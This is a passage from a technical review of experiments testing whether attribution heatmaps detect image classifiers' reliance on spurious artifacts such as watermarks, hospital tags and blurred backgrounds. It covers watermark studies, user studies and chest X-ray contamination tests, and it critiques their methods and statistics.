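| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For two groups of equal size whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the variance explained is $d^2/(d^2+4)$. By this formula, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variance in RIW on watermarked images for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP with the alpha-beta rule. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen map from the confounded networks has a higher RIW than one from the balanced networks about 69% of the time for Integrated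 Gradients and 76% for LRP, compared with 50% by chance. The maps therefore carry some information about confounding, and the claim that these methods have next to no ability to tell the two cases apart is too strong.

This information may still not help an auditor identify confounded networks. Suppose the auditor uses Integrated Gradients on watermarked cat pictures and flags every map with an RIW above 1.8. On the same assumption, this would flag about 65% of the maps from confounded networks, 37% from balanced ones and 97% from clean ones. If 10% of networks are confounded and the rest are balanced, a flag raises the probability of confounding from 10% to 16%. If the rest are clean, a flag lowers it to 7%.

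Which of these comparisons matters depends on where the test images come from. Images from the same source as the training data will rarely contain a watermark that the network has never seen, so the balanced networks are the relevant comparison. Images from a new hospital or website may well contain one, and highlighting it would then be very weak evidence that the network relies on it.

An auditor could also average the RIW over hundreds of images from one network, which the calculation above does not cover. How well that worked would depend on how much the averages differ between networks with the same training. If they typically vary by 0.05, the gap of 0.17 would separate confounded from balanced networks almost perfectly, but if they vary by 0.3, averaging would hardly help. The published averages do not show this variation, because each one pools five networks. The pooling also probably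 makes the standard deviations in the table smaller than they would be for the maps of a single network.

Even if the networks' scores separated well, the auditor would have to know that 1.72 is normal for this watermark and 1.89 is high. The edge filter cannot provide that baseline, since it gives cats 1.79 and dogs 1.58, while Integrated Gradients gives the balanced networks 1.72 and 1.64. The best way to get a baseline would be to train balanced networks, but anyone who can do that already suspects the watermark and knows which images have it.

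### The clean networks may really be using the watermark

Adding watermarks to the test images lowered the clean networks' area under the curve from 0.898 to 0.871 on balanced images and 0.847 on confounded ones. The lower score on the confounded images, where most dogs have the watermark and most cats do not, suggests that on average the watermark shifted the clean networks' predictions towards "cat". A shift towards "dog" would have made the score higher on the confounded images than on the balanced ones.

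The clean networks had no chance to learn about the watermark, yet their maps highlight it most. On balanced test images, only the clean networks lose accuracy compared with unmarked images. They therefore respond to the watermark, and a map that highlights it may be accurate about the prediction without indicating a shortcut. This weakens the claim that the maps depend on the image and hardly at all on the model.

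The balanced networks may also respond to the watermark. Their accuracy hardly suffers, possibly because they use the watermark as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that such a network would not need correcting, and that trying to correct it could make it worse. All three kinds of network may thus respond to the watermark for different reasons, which RIW cannot distinguish.

The reversed encoding provides the best evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Networks trained on the reversed images were about as accurate and relied on the watermark about as much, yet for three methods the watermark went from raising the attribution in its area to lowering it. The networks' use of the watermark is unlikely to have changed so much while their performance on every test set stayed nearly the same, so a good part of the effect for those three methods must come from the attribution formula.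 The question remains open for Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule.

Two measurements missing from the reported results would help settle the question. The first is RIW for networks with random weights, which would show how much of the highlighting occurs when a network has learned nothing. The second is how much the output changes when the watermark is added to each picture. One could then check whether pictures with a large change also have a large attribution.

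RIW's use of absolute values also affects the result. In a confounded network, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in nearly every picture, while in a balanced network its positive and negative contributions should largely cancel, within a picture or across pictures. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs to measure general importance regardless of class, and many people read heatmaps that way. But an auditor who keeps the signs might separate confounded from balanced networks better than the study suggests.

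### One small network and five methods

The networks were small by current standards. The watermark networks had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and were trained from scratch on 6,720 images. Clark and colleagues chose this standard design because they were testing attribution methods and wanted results comparable with earlier work, including the horse study. But the horse classifier that relied on the photographer's tag was not a neural network, so the experiment does not re-create that case. It does show how easily a watermark can appear on a heatmap for reasons other than the network's reliance on it. Larger networks may be better at ignoring an unfamiliar watermark, which would reduce false alarms from novelty, but some attribution methods lose more information about the later layers as networks get deeper.

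The study used the default settings of two software packages. Some researchers have proposed tuning the settings of attribution methods, but Clark and colleagues object that this normally requires knowing in advance what the map ought to highlight. A method tuned to highlight cats, or tumours that a doctor has already outlined, may be worse at revealing a cue that nobody expected. This is a good argument against tuning to annotated images, but a weaker one against changing the baseline from black to grey, which requires no annotations.

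The choice of methods is the more serious limit. The watermark and lightness experiments left out Grad-CAM and the plain input gradient, which had done comparatively well in several earlier tests. They also left out LIME, occlusion and all other methods that hide parts of the image. Clark and colleagues' 2023 work on T and L shapes covered more methods but did not vary whether an artifact was correlated with the label. Occlusion would have been especially useful to test because it measures changes in the model's output and does not multiply gradients by pixel values. It might still respond to the watermark in a clean network, because the watermark does disturb that network, but it would be less likely to do so in a balanced one. The 2026 paper claims in its title that salience drives "machine learning model explanations", but its evidence covers only five methods for producing them.

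Clark and colleagues suggest that salience may also explain other apparent successes of attribution. In Atari games, the objects that matter contrast with a plain background, and brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them. A map could highlight the right objects only because they are conspicuous. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to repeat such studies with equally conspicuous objects unrelated to the label, but the watermark experiments do not measure how often it happens.

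### Reception so far

Clark's March 2026 slides on *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) list the watermark study as under review at *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and no published version seems to have appeared by early October. Haufe and colleagues published the related position paper in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but its publication doesn't mean that these experiments have been peer reviewed.

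There also seems to be no direct reply from the developers of LRP. The two camps are less separate than this may suggest, as Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of the horse study, also co-wrote the 2021 simulations in which LRP and other methods failed to reject suppressors. He and Grégoire Montavon, another of LRP's original developers, continue to use attribution against Clever Hans effects. In October 2026, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, proposed scoring recognisable patterns in place of pixels. Their method writes an image as a sum of patterns $d_j$ from a chosen dictionary, each with a weight $\alpha_j$, plus a remainder. With LRP, a pattern's score is

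$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_j d_{ji}}{x_i}R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the ordinary score of pixel $i$. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and a pattern supplies 0.6 of it, the pattern gets two-thirds of that pixel's score. A watermark would be easier to recognise in such an explanation, but if its brightness has inflated the pixel scores, the pattern inherits the error. The same framework also allows occlusion, which subtracts the pattern from the image and measures the change in the output:

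$$R_j=f(x)-f(x-\alpha_j d_j)$$

This version does not depend on pixel scores and would be well worth trying on the confounded, balanced and clean networks.

Nobody appears to have repeated the watermark experiment on larger networks or on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, called tokens, and process them together. The nearest relevant work is *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). It removes one token at a time, measures how much the prediction for the correct class changes, and compares the result with maps that take less compute. Maps of the network's attention agreed weakly with the measured influence for one model and moderately for another, and Grad-CAM was unsuitable as a substitute. These results give some reason to doubt that switching to transformers would by itself make heatmaps reliable. But the paper compares different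 maps of the same model, so it doesn't show whether a transformer that has learned to rely on a watermark would highlight it more than one that has not.

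## Clean and contaminated models compared when the artifact is unknown

Clark and colleagues could score the attribution inside the watermark's outline only because they had added the watermark themselves. An auditor who receives someone else's model has no outline and may not suspect an artifact. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation in 2022. In their example, an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her, so she has to find out from the explanations.

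They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth ("bone age"), to grade arthritis in knees from 0 to 4, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. To make a confounded model, they added an artifact to the training images of one class, such as all the hands of children before puberty. The artifact was a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They used a six-layer network and the much larger ResNet-50, and trained five models of each kind from different starting weights.

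The spurious score was above 0.85 for the confounded models and below 0.1 for the clean ones. A clean model may still respond to a tag, but seldom strongly enough to change its answer. The reported watermark results include no check of whether the artifact changes the answer. But Adebayo and colleagues had no balanced models, and a tag may stand out on a clean model's map because the model has never seen one. They also acknowledge that their clean models may rely on some other artifact already in the data.

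### Four comparisons between maps

They compared maps in four ways. The ideal map here is one that highlights the artifact and nothing else.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | A high score suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Confounded model, image with the artifact | Ideal map | The method finds the artifact when the model relies on it |
| Cause for concern | Confounded model, image without the artifact | Clean model's map of the same image | An auditor whose images lack the artifact would notice nothing |
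| False alarm | Clean model, image with the artifact | Confounded model's map of the same image | A clean model could pass for a confounded one |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Clean model, image with the artifact | Ideal map | The method highlights an artifact that the model does not rely on |

For heatmaps, each score is a structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. In a small window with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

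$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small and prevent division by zero. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high, because two pictures of random noise scored less than 0.00023 in their own check.

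This scale is harder to interpret when one of the pictures is an ideal map, which is black except for the artifact. The formula gives exactly 1 wherever both pictures are black. If a heatmap and the ideal map are black in the same 60% of the windows, the score is about 0.6 even if the heatmap misses the tag completely and scores 0 in the other windows. A single score therefore does not show that a heatmap highlights the tag. The difference in score between confounded and clean models is more informative, since black areas raise the scores of both.

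### The tag

The study tested the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (here 50), which makes the map less speckled:

$$M(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_n)$$

where each $\varepsilon_n$ is a fresh sample of random noise. The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for images with the tag, first for confounded models and then for clean ones.

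| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The clean models' maps are nearly as close to the ideal "only the tag matters" map as the contaminated models' maps are, so the first number in each pair is not enough to show that the methods find the tag, though alone it would make them look fairly good at it. With input gradients on dog breeds, the clean model's maps are even closer to the ideal (0.76 against 0.71), although that model does not rely on the tag. The largest gaps, about 0.2, are for bone age with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

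Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Guided Backpropagation detects a known artifact best but is also more prone to false alarms, because its scores are high for both clean and contaminated models. But an auditor could correct for high scores by raising the threshold, so the gap between the two kinds of model, relative to how much individual models vary, matters more. Guided Backpropagation has the widest gap for knees and dogs and nearly the widest for hands. This is surprising, because its maps hardly changed when the 2018 tests randomised the network's weights. The contaminated models may have learned to detect the tag in their early layers, which these maps do reflect. The published averages don't show how far the scores of individual models overlap, so we cannot tell from them how many clean models a given threshold would flag.

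The false-alarm measure that directly compares a clean model's map with a confounded model's ranges from 0.45 to 0.73 for the tag. It is the least useful of the four measures because two maps of the same X-ray may look alike just because both show the bones.

### Images without the artifact

The cause-for-concern measure comes closest to the engineer's problem because it tests whether the confounded model's maps still look odd when none of her X-rays has a tag. For the tag models, the confounded and clean versions produced maps with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation.

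Adebayo and colleagues infer that the methods give no warning when the artifact is unknown. The results for Guided Backpropagation are consistent with that conclusion. The results for the other methods seem to be evidence against it, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak on the study's own scale and would mean that learning about the tag had considerably changed the maps of untagged images.

Both readings need a baseline, because two clean networks that start from different random weights also produce different maps. The study does not report how different these maps are, although it had five clean models for each setting to compare. If two clean models typically agree at 0.37, confounding has left no visible trace on untagged images, whereas agreement at 0.70 would mean it has left a large one. Even a large trace would not help the engineer much, because she has only one model and would need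 to know what a clean model's map of the same knee looks like.

### The blur

With the blurred background, all four methods did badly even at detecting a known artifact. The confounded models relied on the blur by the same standard, with a spurious score above 0.85, yet their maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map. For bone age with input gradients, the confounded models' maps were more similar to those of the clean models, which ignored the blur (0.48), than to the ideal map (0.21).

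A blur removes edges and contrast, so methods that respond to salience would probably miss it. The comparison with the tag is inexact because the ideal map for the blur covers the whole background, while the one for the tag covers only a small patch. The blur's map therefore mostly lacks the black areas that raise the tag scores. A separate table in the paper's appendix gives the bone-age blur models scores of 0.70 for input gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation under the undefined label "SISM-GT". If the label means similarity to the ideal map for confounded models on images with the artifact, as the corresponding numbers for the tag suggest, these scores contradict the main blur results (0.21 and 0.13), and the paper does not explain why.

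Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not heatmaps. In TCAV, the user supplies a concept as a set of example images. The method finds the direction in the network's hidden layers that separates these images from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises a class's score. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, and it did not falsely report such reliance in the clean models, but it failed to detect reliance on the blur. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the loss on a test image. If the test image has a tag and the model relies on tags, many of the top-ranked training images have tags too.

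Both methods need somebody to suspect the tag first, either to supply it as a concept or to pick a tagged test image. Cutting images into segments could generate the concepts automatically, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Heatmaps have a similar requirement. The study advises anyone checking a suspicion to compute maps for images that contain the artifact and for the class associated with it. An auditor who looks only at explanations for "after puberty" may miss a tag that the model uses as evidence for "before puberty".

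### A trained network as the judge

Cardozo and colleagues replied in the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores*. They first objected to SSIM, because noise maps in their artificial example scored nearly as well as perfect ones on known-signal detection (0.965 against 1.000). The other measures did no better. On the false-alarm measure, perfect maps scored 0.990 and noise maps 0.996, both close to the worst possible value, even though the perfect maps were built to highlight a stripe for the confounded model and the shape itself for the clean one.

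This is hard to square with the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues reported for random pictures. One possible explanation is the scale of the values. For two unrelated noise maps with equal means and standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance is about zero and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\approx\frac{c_2}{2\sigma^2+c_2}$$

With the usual $c_2$ of 0.0009 for pictures with values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an SSIM score of 0.01, but reducing the standard deviation to 0.005 raises the score to 0.95. SSIM scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both scaled their maps the same way. The tag results still have some value because all four methods went through the same procedure for both kinds of model, but this dependence on scale is a good reason not to rely on verbal labels such as "moderate similarity".

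Cardozo and colleagues' alternative to SSIM, a classifier that guesses from a map whether the model relies on the artifact, is based on information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two kinds of map. The divergence is 0 if reliant and non-reliant models produce the same distribution of maps, and the classifier then loses a full bit per map, as a coin toss would. It is 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the optimum for this to hold, so the published score is plain accuracy. A high score proves that the maps contain information, while a score of 0.5 might only mean that the classifier was too weak to extract it.

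The networks had the simple task of naming the shape in images from dSprites, which contains flat shapes, or 3dshapes, which contains rendered solid objects. The artifact was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for Integrated Gradients on dSprites, after training on 70 models of each kind and testing on the other 30.

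| Test images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Associated class, with the artifact | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Other classes, with the artifact | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Associated class, without the artifact | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Other classes, without the artifact | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

So the heatmaps carry information about a model's reliance on the artifact, even for images that don't contain it. On 3dshapes, accuracy was between 0.98 and 1.00 for nearly every artifact and type of image, including artifact-free images from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

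It is less clear what the classifier was responding to. The paper calls the non-reliant models' training set clean, but also says these models learned to be invariant to the artifact, which would require them to have seen it. Whether they saw it matters because exposure alone can change a map a great deal. In the watermark experiment, assuming normally distributed scores, a single threshold on Integrated Gradients would have distinguished confounded from clean networks with about 82% accuracy on maps of watermarked cats, but confounded from balanced networks with only about 64%. An accuracy of 0.80 would therefore be impressive if the non-reliant models were balanced, but rather ordinary if they were clean.

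The word "unknown" in the paper's subtitle also needs qualifying. The classifier was not given the square's location, but it was trained on maps from 70 models that relied on that square. An auditor facing an unknown artifact has no such collection. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on maps from models that rely on a square and try it on maps from models that rely on a stripe. If it still did well, the maps would contain some general sign of a shortcut that auditors could learn to look for.

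If 10% of models are confounded and the classifier correctly labels 80% of maps from clean and confounded models alike, one suspicious map raises the probability that the model is confounded from 10% to 31%. That is useful to an auditor, and many maps of the same model might give stronger evidence. But a person with one model and no labelled examples cannot be expected to match a network that learned from 140 models.

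### People looking at maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) reported a more favourable result than the later work on tags, using a much larger artifact. They put every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

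The researchers compared the attribution maps with a mask that covered the background but not the animal. Across 190 images, 13 of the 15 attribution methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70. With a second mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, which the researchers took as evidence that the methods identify the background. But they had made the second mask by weighting the first with the attribution that the same method gave to the background alone, so a high score shows mainly that adding an animal leaves the rest of the map unchanged. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 with the first mask and 0.98 with the second. The researchers did not compare these results with those from a network that ignored backgrounds, and a background covers so much of the picture that almost any map will give it some attribution.

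In a study from the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings follow.

| Map | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds | Model trained with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
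| Input gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With two of the three kinds of map, people rated the confounded model clearly lower, and most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended it. They were more certain about the model with wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong, and they also used the predictions to reject a model whose top layer had random weights. Judging a model by its predictions does not reveal a confounder, because a confounded model is usually right on images from the same source as its training data. No group in the reported ratings saw only the predictions, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed.

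The 2022 study added such a group. Its 200 participants also rated a dog-breed classifier using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, influential training images or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings separately for participants who knew about possible artifacts and those who did not.

| Participants saw | Uninformed, clean model | Uninformed, confounded model | Informed, clean model | Informed, confounded model |
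|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for uninformed participants, and that only TCAV worked for informed ones. They count an explanation as working only if people reject the confounded model, and only the informed TCAV group gave that model a median rating below 3 out of 5. This is a sensible standard for deployment, because an engineer who rates a defective model 3 might well let it through.

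The table is slightly more encouraging about whether heatmaps carry any signal. Participants who didn't know about artifacts and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the confounded model a median rating one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Knowing about artifacts did not widen the SmoothGrad gap. But whole-number medians are coarse and can shift for odd reasons. For example, participants who knew about artifacts but saw no explanation preferred the confounded model, which presumably means nothing. The participants were also less expert than the paper's references to practitioners suggest, since 99 of the 200 reported limited or no familiarity with machine learning.

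### Predicting the model instead of rating it

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) got a considerably better result by giving people a different task. They trained a network to tell huskies from wolves on biased images so that, like the classifier in the LIME study, it relied on the background. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then saw seven new images without heatmaps and had to predict how the network would classify them. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so people who only recognised the animals would do no better than chance.

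The usefulness of a method is the participants' accuracy after training with its maps, relative to their accuracy after training without maps:

$$U=\frac{P(\text{person's guess}=f(x)\mid\text{trained with maps})}{P(\text{person's guess}=f(x)\mid\text{trained without maps})}$$

The experiment had 242 participants, each in only one of eight groups of about 30. This avoids the main weakness of the LIME study, in which the same students answered before and after seeing the maps. One group received a saliency map computed from the image alone, as a model-free baseline.

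| Maps during training | Average accuracy over three sessions | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 1 |
| Computed from the image alone | 59% | 0.95 |
| Input gradient | 66% | 1.06 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps, but the image-only maps scored low. If heatmaps helped only by drawing attention to conspicuous things or by making people look harder, the image-only maps should have helped too. So the useful maps gave people information about this network that they could not get from the image.

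The experiment still provides little evidence about false alarms, because every participant studied the same biased network. Repeating the task with a clean network could detect misleading maps, since a person who wrongly believes that a network uses the background will make wrong predictions about it. Colin and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed a practice session on inferring a model's rule from maps, so their result applies to people who can already read a heatmap in an easy case.

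Maps were less helpful in the other two tasks. When participants had to predict how a network classified leaves into two plant families, usefulness ranged from 1.05 to 1.13. When they had to predict whether a standard photo classifier would label an animal a red fox or a kit fox, no method helped significantly, and Grad-CAM scored 0.90. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which region a network uses but not what it uses within that region. Knowing that the background matters is enough when the backgrounds are snow and grass, which are easy to tell apart, but knowing that a network uses a fox's ears does not help if both species' ears look alike. Consistent with this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions scored as more visually similar across the two classes. With only three tasks, this evidence is suggestive at best.

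The same limitation would apply to many confounders. A map that highlights the background of a blurred photograph does not show whether the network responds to the blur, the colour or the scenery. Colin and colleagues also found that a common automatic test of heatmaps, which deletes the highlighted pixels and measures the drop in the class score, did not predict which methods helped people, and if anything, the methods that did well on it were less useful.

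### Why the user studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of methods. Grad-CAM and occlusion helped most with the huskies and wolves, and neither was in the user studies of 2020 and 2022. Colin and colleagues think that coarse maps suit a coarse feature such as a background, while input gradients break it into scattered dots. The studies' results contradict each other less than their conclusions do. SmoothGrad, the only heatmap method that all three gave to participants, moved their judgments in the right direction each time. It lowered the rating of the confounded model relative to the clean one by two points in 2020 and by one in 2022, and it raised the accuracy of participants' predictions from 62% to 74% in the study of huskies and wolves.

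Visibility probably matters as well. The backgrounds in the two more favourable studies filled much of the picture and looked quite different from one class to another. The artifacts in the 2022 study included a small tag and a blur that people might not notice even in the photograph. The informed group succeeded with TCAV only when the artifact was visible. But no study varied the size of an artifact while keeping the rest of the design fixed, so we can't say how much of the difference visibility explains.

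Participants' prior knowledge is harder to compare. Colin and colleagues did not mention snow, but they told participants that the network made mistakes and asked them to work out its behaviour, so they were all looking for a rule. The quality testers had a more general question. But telling participants explicitly about artifacts did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad in 2022, which suggests that a hint is not enough when the maps are hard to read.

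Rejecting a model also requires more than predicting its answers, which a person can do just by noticing that snow goes with "wolf". To reject the model, they have to notice the artifact, decide that the model should not be using it, and consider this serious enough to outweigh a series of correct predictions. Somebody might see the tag on every map and still recommend the model. A rating cannot distinguish this person from one who never noticed the tag, so it probably underestimates how much people learn from maps. Ratings may be closer to practice, though, where someone has to decide whether to use the model.

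Earlier studies are similarly mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images. Colin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Leon Sixt and others in which people had to identify the features that biased a model on synthetic images. Concept-based and counterfactual explanations did not help them, but the study did not test heatmaps.

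None of the three main user studies reports a separate condition in which people judge a clean model from its maps of images that contain the artifact, which is when a false alarm would occur. For dog breeds, the similarity between SmoothGrad's maps and the ideal "only the tag" map was 0.76 for confounded models and 0.73 for clean ones. People who saw the clean models' maps of tagged dogs might therefore reject those models almost as often as the confounded ones.

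## Experiments with graded contamination or a known correct answer

The best evidence that a heatmap can respond to a learned confounder comes from chest X-rays. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart after adding an artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays from patients with the condition, and to none of the other patients' X-rays. The artifact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image.

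Only patients with the condition had the artifact, so at every level above 0% its presence showed for certain that a patient had the condition. The level determined how strongly its absence suggested that a patient did not have the condition, and how well a classifier could do using the artifact alone. The table shows both for equal numbers of patients with and without the condition.

| Share of positive cases with the artifact | Chance of an enlarged heart if the artifact is absent | Area under the ROC curve using the artifact alone |
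|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

On test images contaminated to the same degree, the real classifiers' area under the curve also rose with the level of contamination and almost reached 1 at 100%.

Sun and colleagues scored the maps on two measures. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artifact's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the map, so a random map would score about 0.1. The second is the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the artifact. A good method should have low sensitivity and high correlation at 0% contamination, and high sensitivity and low correlation above it.

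They applied Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, region-based SHAP and Gifsplanation to a standard ResNet-50. Gifsplanation generates a version of the X-ray that the classifier would assign to the other class. They also tested their own classifier, Attri-Net, which produces a map as part of its prediction. SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal pattern. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artifact.

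Neither the artifact's salience nor its novelty can explain why a method scores higher on contaminated classifiers. The artifact looks the same whichever classifier is tested, and it is new only to the classifier trained at 0% contamination. In this respect, SHAP passed a harder test than the methods in the watermark study, whose maps highlighted the watermark most in clean networks. However, the experiment included no balanced classifiers.

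### Only the X-rays that flip

Sun and colleagues computed both measures only on X-rays for which the artifact changed the classifier's prediction, using at most 100 per setting. This filter is sensible for contaminated classifiers because it guarantees that the artifact affected the predictions, so an accurate map should highlight it.

At 0% contamination, the same filter keeps only the X-rays on which the artifact changed the classifier's answer, so a map that highlights the artifact may be correct. Sun and colleagues nevertheless expect an ideal method to have zero sensitivity there, because the classifier had no chance to learn the artifact. The X-rays that the filter removes, on which the artifact made no difference to the answer, are the ones most likely to reveal a false alarm.

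How strongly an accurate map should highlight a tag depends on how much the tag changes the prediction. Suppose adding a tag moves a clean classifier's probability of disease from 0.48 to 0.52, and a confounded classifier's from 0.10 to 0.95. Both answers flip, so both X-rays count. The tag probably doesn't belong in the top 10% of the first map, but it certainly does in the second. A good method should therefore have low sensitivity at 0% contamination and high sensitivity above it, but the scores at 0% are not false-alarm rates.

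They may also come from very few X-rays, because a tag should rarely change a clean classifier's answer. Some results at 100% are missing because no X-ray passed the filter. This is odd, since a classifier that gets its near-perfect score from the artifact should change its answer when the artifact disappears. The paper does not explain this.

The filter does not justify Guided Backpropagation's scores, because the correct score at 0%, whatever it is, should be lower than the score for a classifier that treats the tag as proof of disease.

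SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to size, because one of the regions SHAP hides can easily cover a whole tag. A long thin line crosses many regions, each mostly ordinary X-ray. If a line covers 2% of the image and the regions it crosses cover 20%, at most half of those regions' area fits into the top 10% of the map. About half of the line would then count as missed, even if SHAP had ranked every region correctly. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret.

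### A classifier that explains itself

Attri-Net first computes a map $M(x)$ of the changes that would make an X-ray look as if the patient did not have the disease. A second network tries to tell the altered X-rays from real disease-free ones, which forces the changes to be realistic. A logistic regression then predicts the disease from a shrunken version $m$ of the map alone:

$$p(\text{disease}\mid x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,m_{ij}\right)$$

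Here $\sigma$ turns a sum into a probability. The explanation is the map multiplied by the weights $w$. Its developers call it faithful because the prediction is computed from exactly these products, which is true of the last step. But a deep network produces the map, and the formula doesn't prevent that network from marking the heart in response to a tag in the corner.

However, the training method makes the tag likely to appear on the map. If only patients with an enlarged heart have tags, an altered X-ray that still has one is easy to recognise as altered, so the network has to learn to erase the tag. Attri-Net therefore gets information about the association between tag and label directly from the training data, as Pattern does.

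A later experiment is consistent with this. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and examined the average map that the model had learned for the disease. The text was legible in this map, which had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747. The text was also faintly visible in the average map for edema (fluid in the lungs), although they had not targeted edema cases. They suggest this is because the two conditions tend to occur together.

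They then retrained the model with a penalty on any part of the map outside the centre of the image, and the sensitivity fell to 0.002. A large fall was to be expected, since the penalty acted on the map itself. They give no comparable figures for a model trained without tags, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Attri-Net also replaces the classifier, so an auditor can't apply it to one that somebody else has already trained.

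### Hiding regions or following gradients

The success of region-based SHAP is consistent with the poor results for GradientSHAP on watermarks, because GradientSHAP does not hide any part of the image. It can give a bright pixel a high score even when the watermark as a whole has no effect.

In the earlier linear model, a watermark brightened 100 pixels whose effects cancelled out, and the absolute attributions tripled although the output stayed the same. Region-based SHAP would hide all 100 pixels together. If it filled them with a uniform colour, the output would not change, so the region would score zero with or without the watermark.

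Some of this advantage comes from adding up the scores before taking absolute values. In the linear example, GradientSHAP's signed scores also add up to zero over the region. Anyone using a gradient method to look for watermarks could therefore add up the signed scores within each region first, although this may help less in a deep network.

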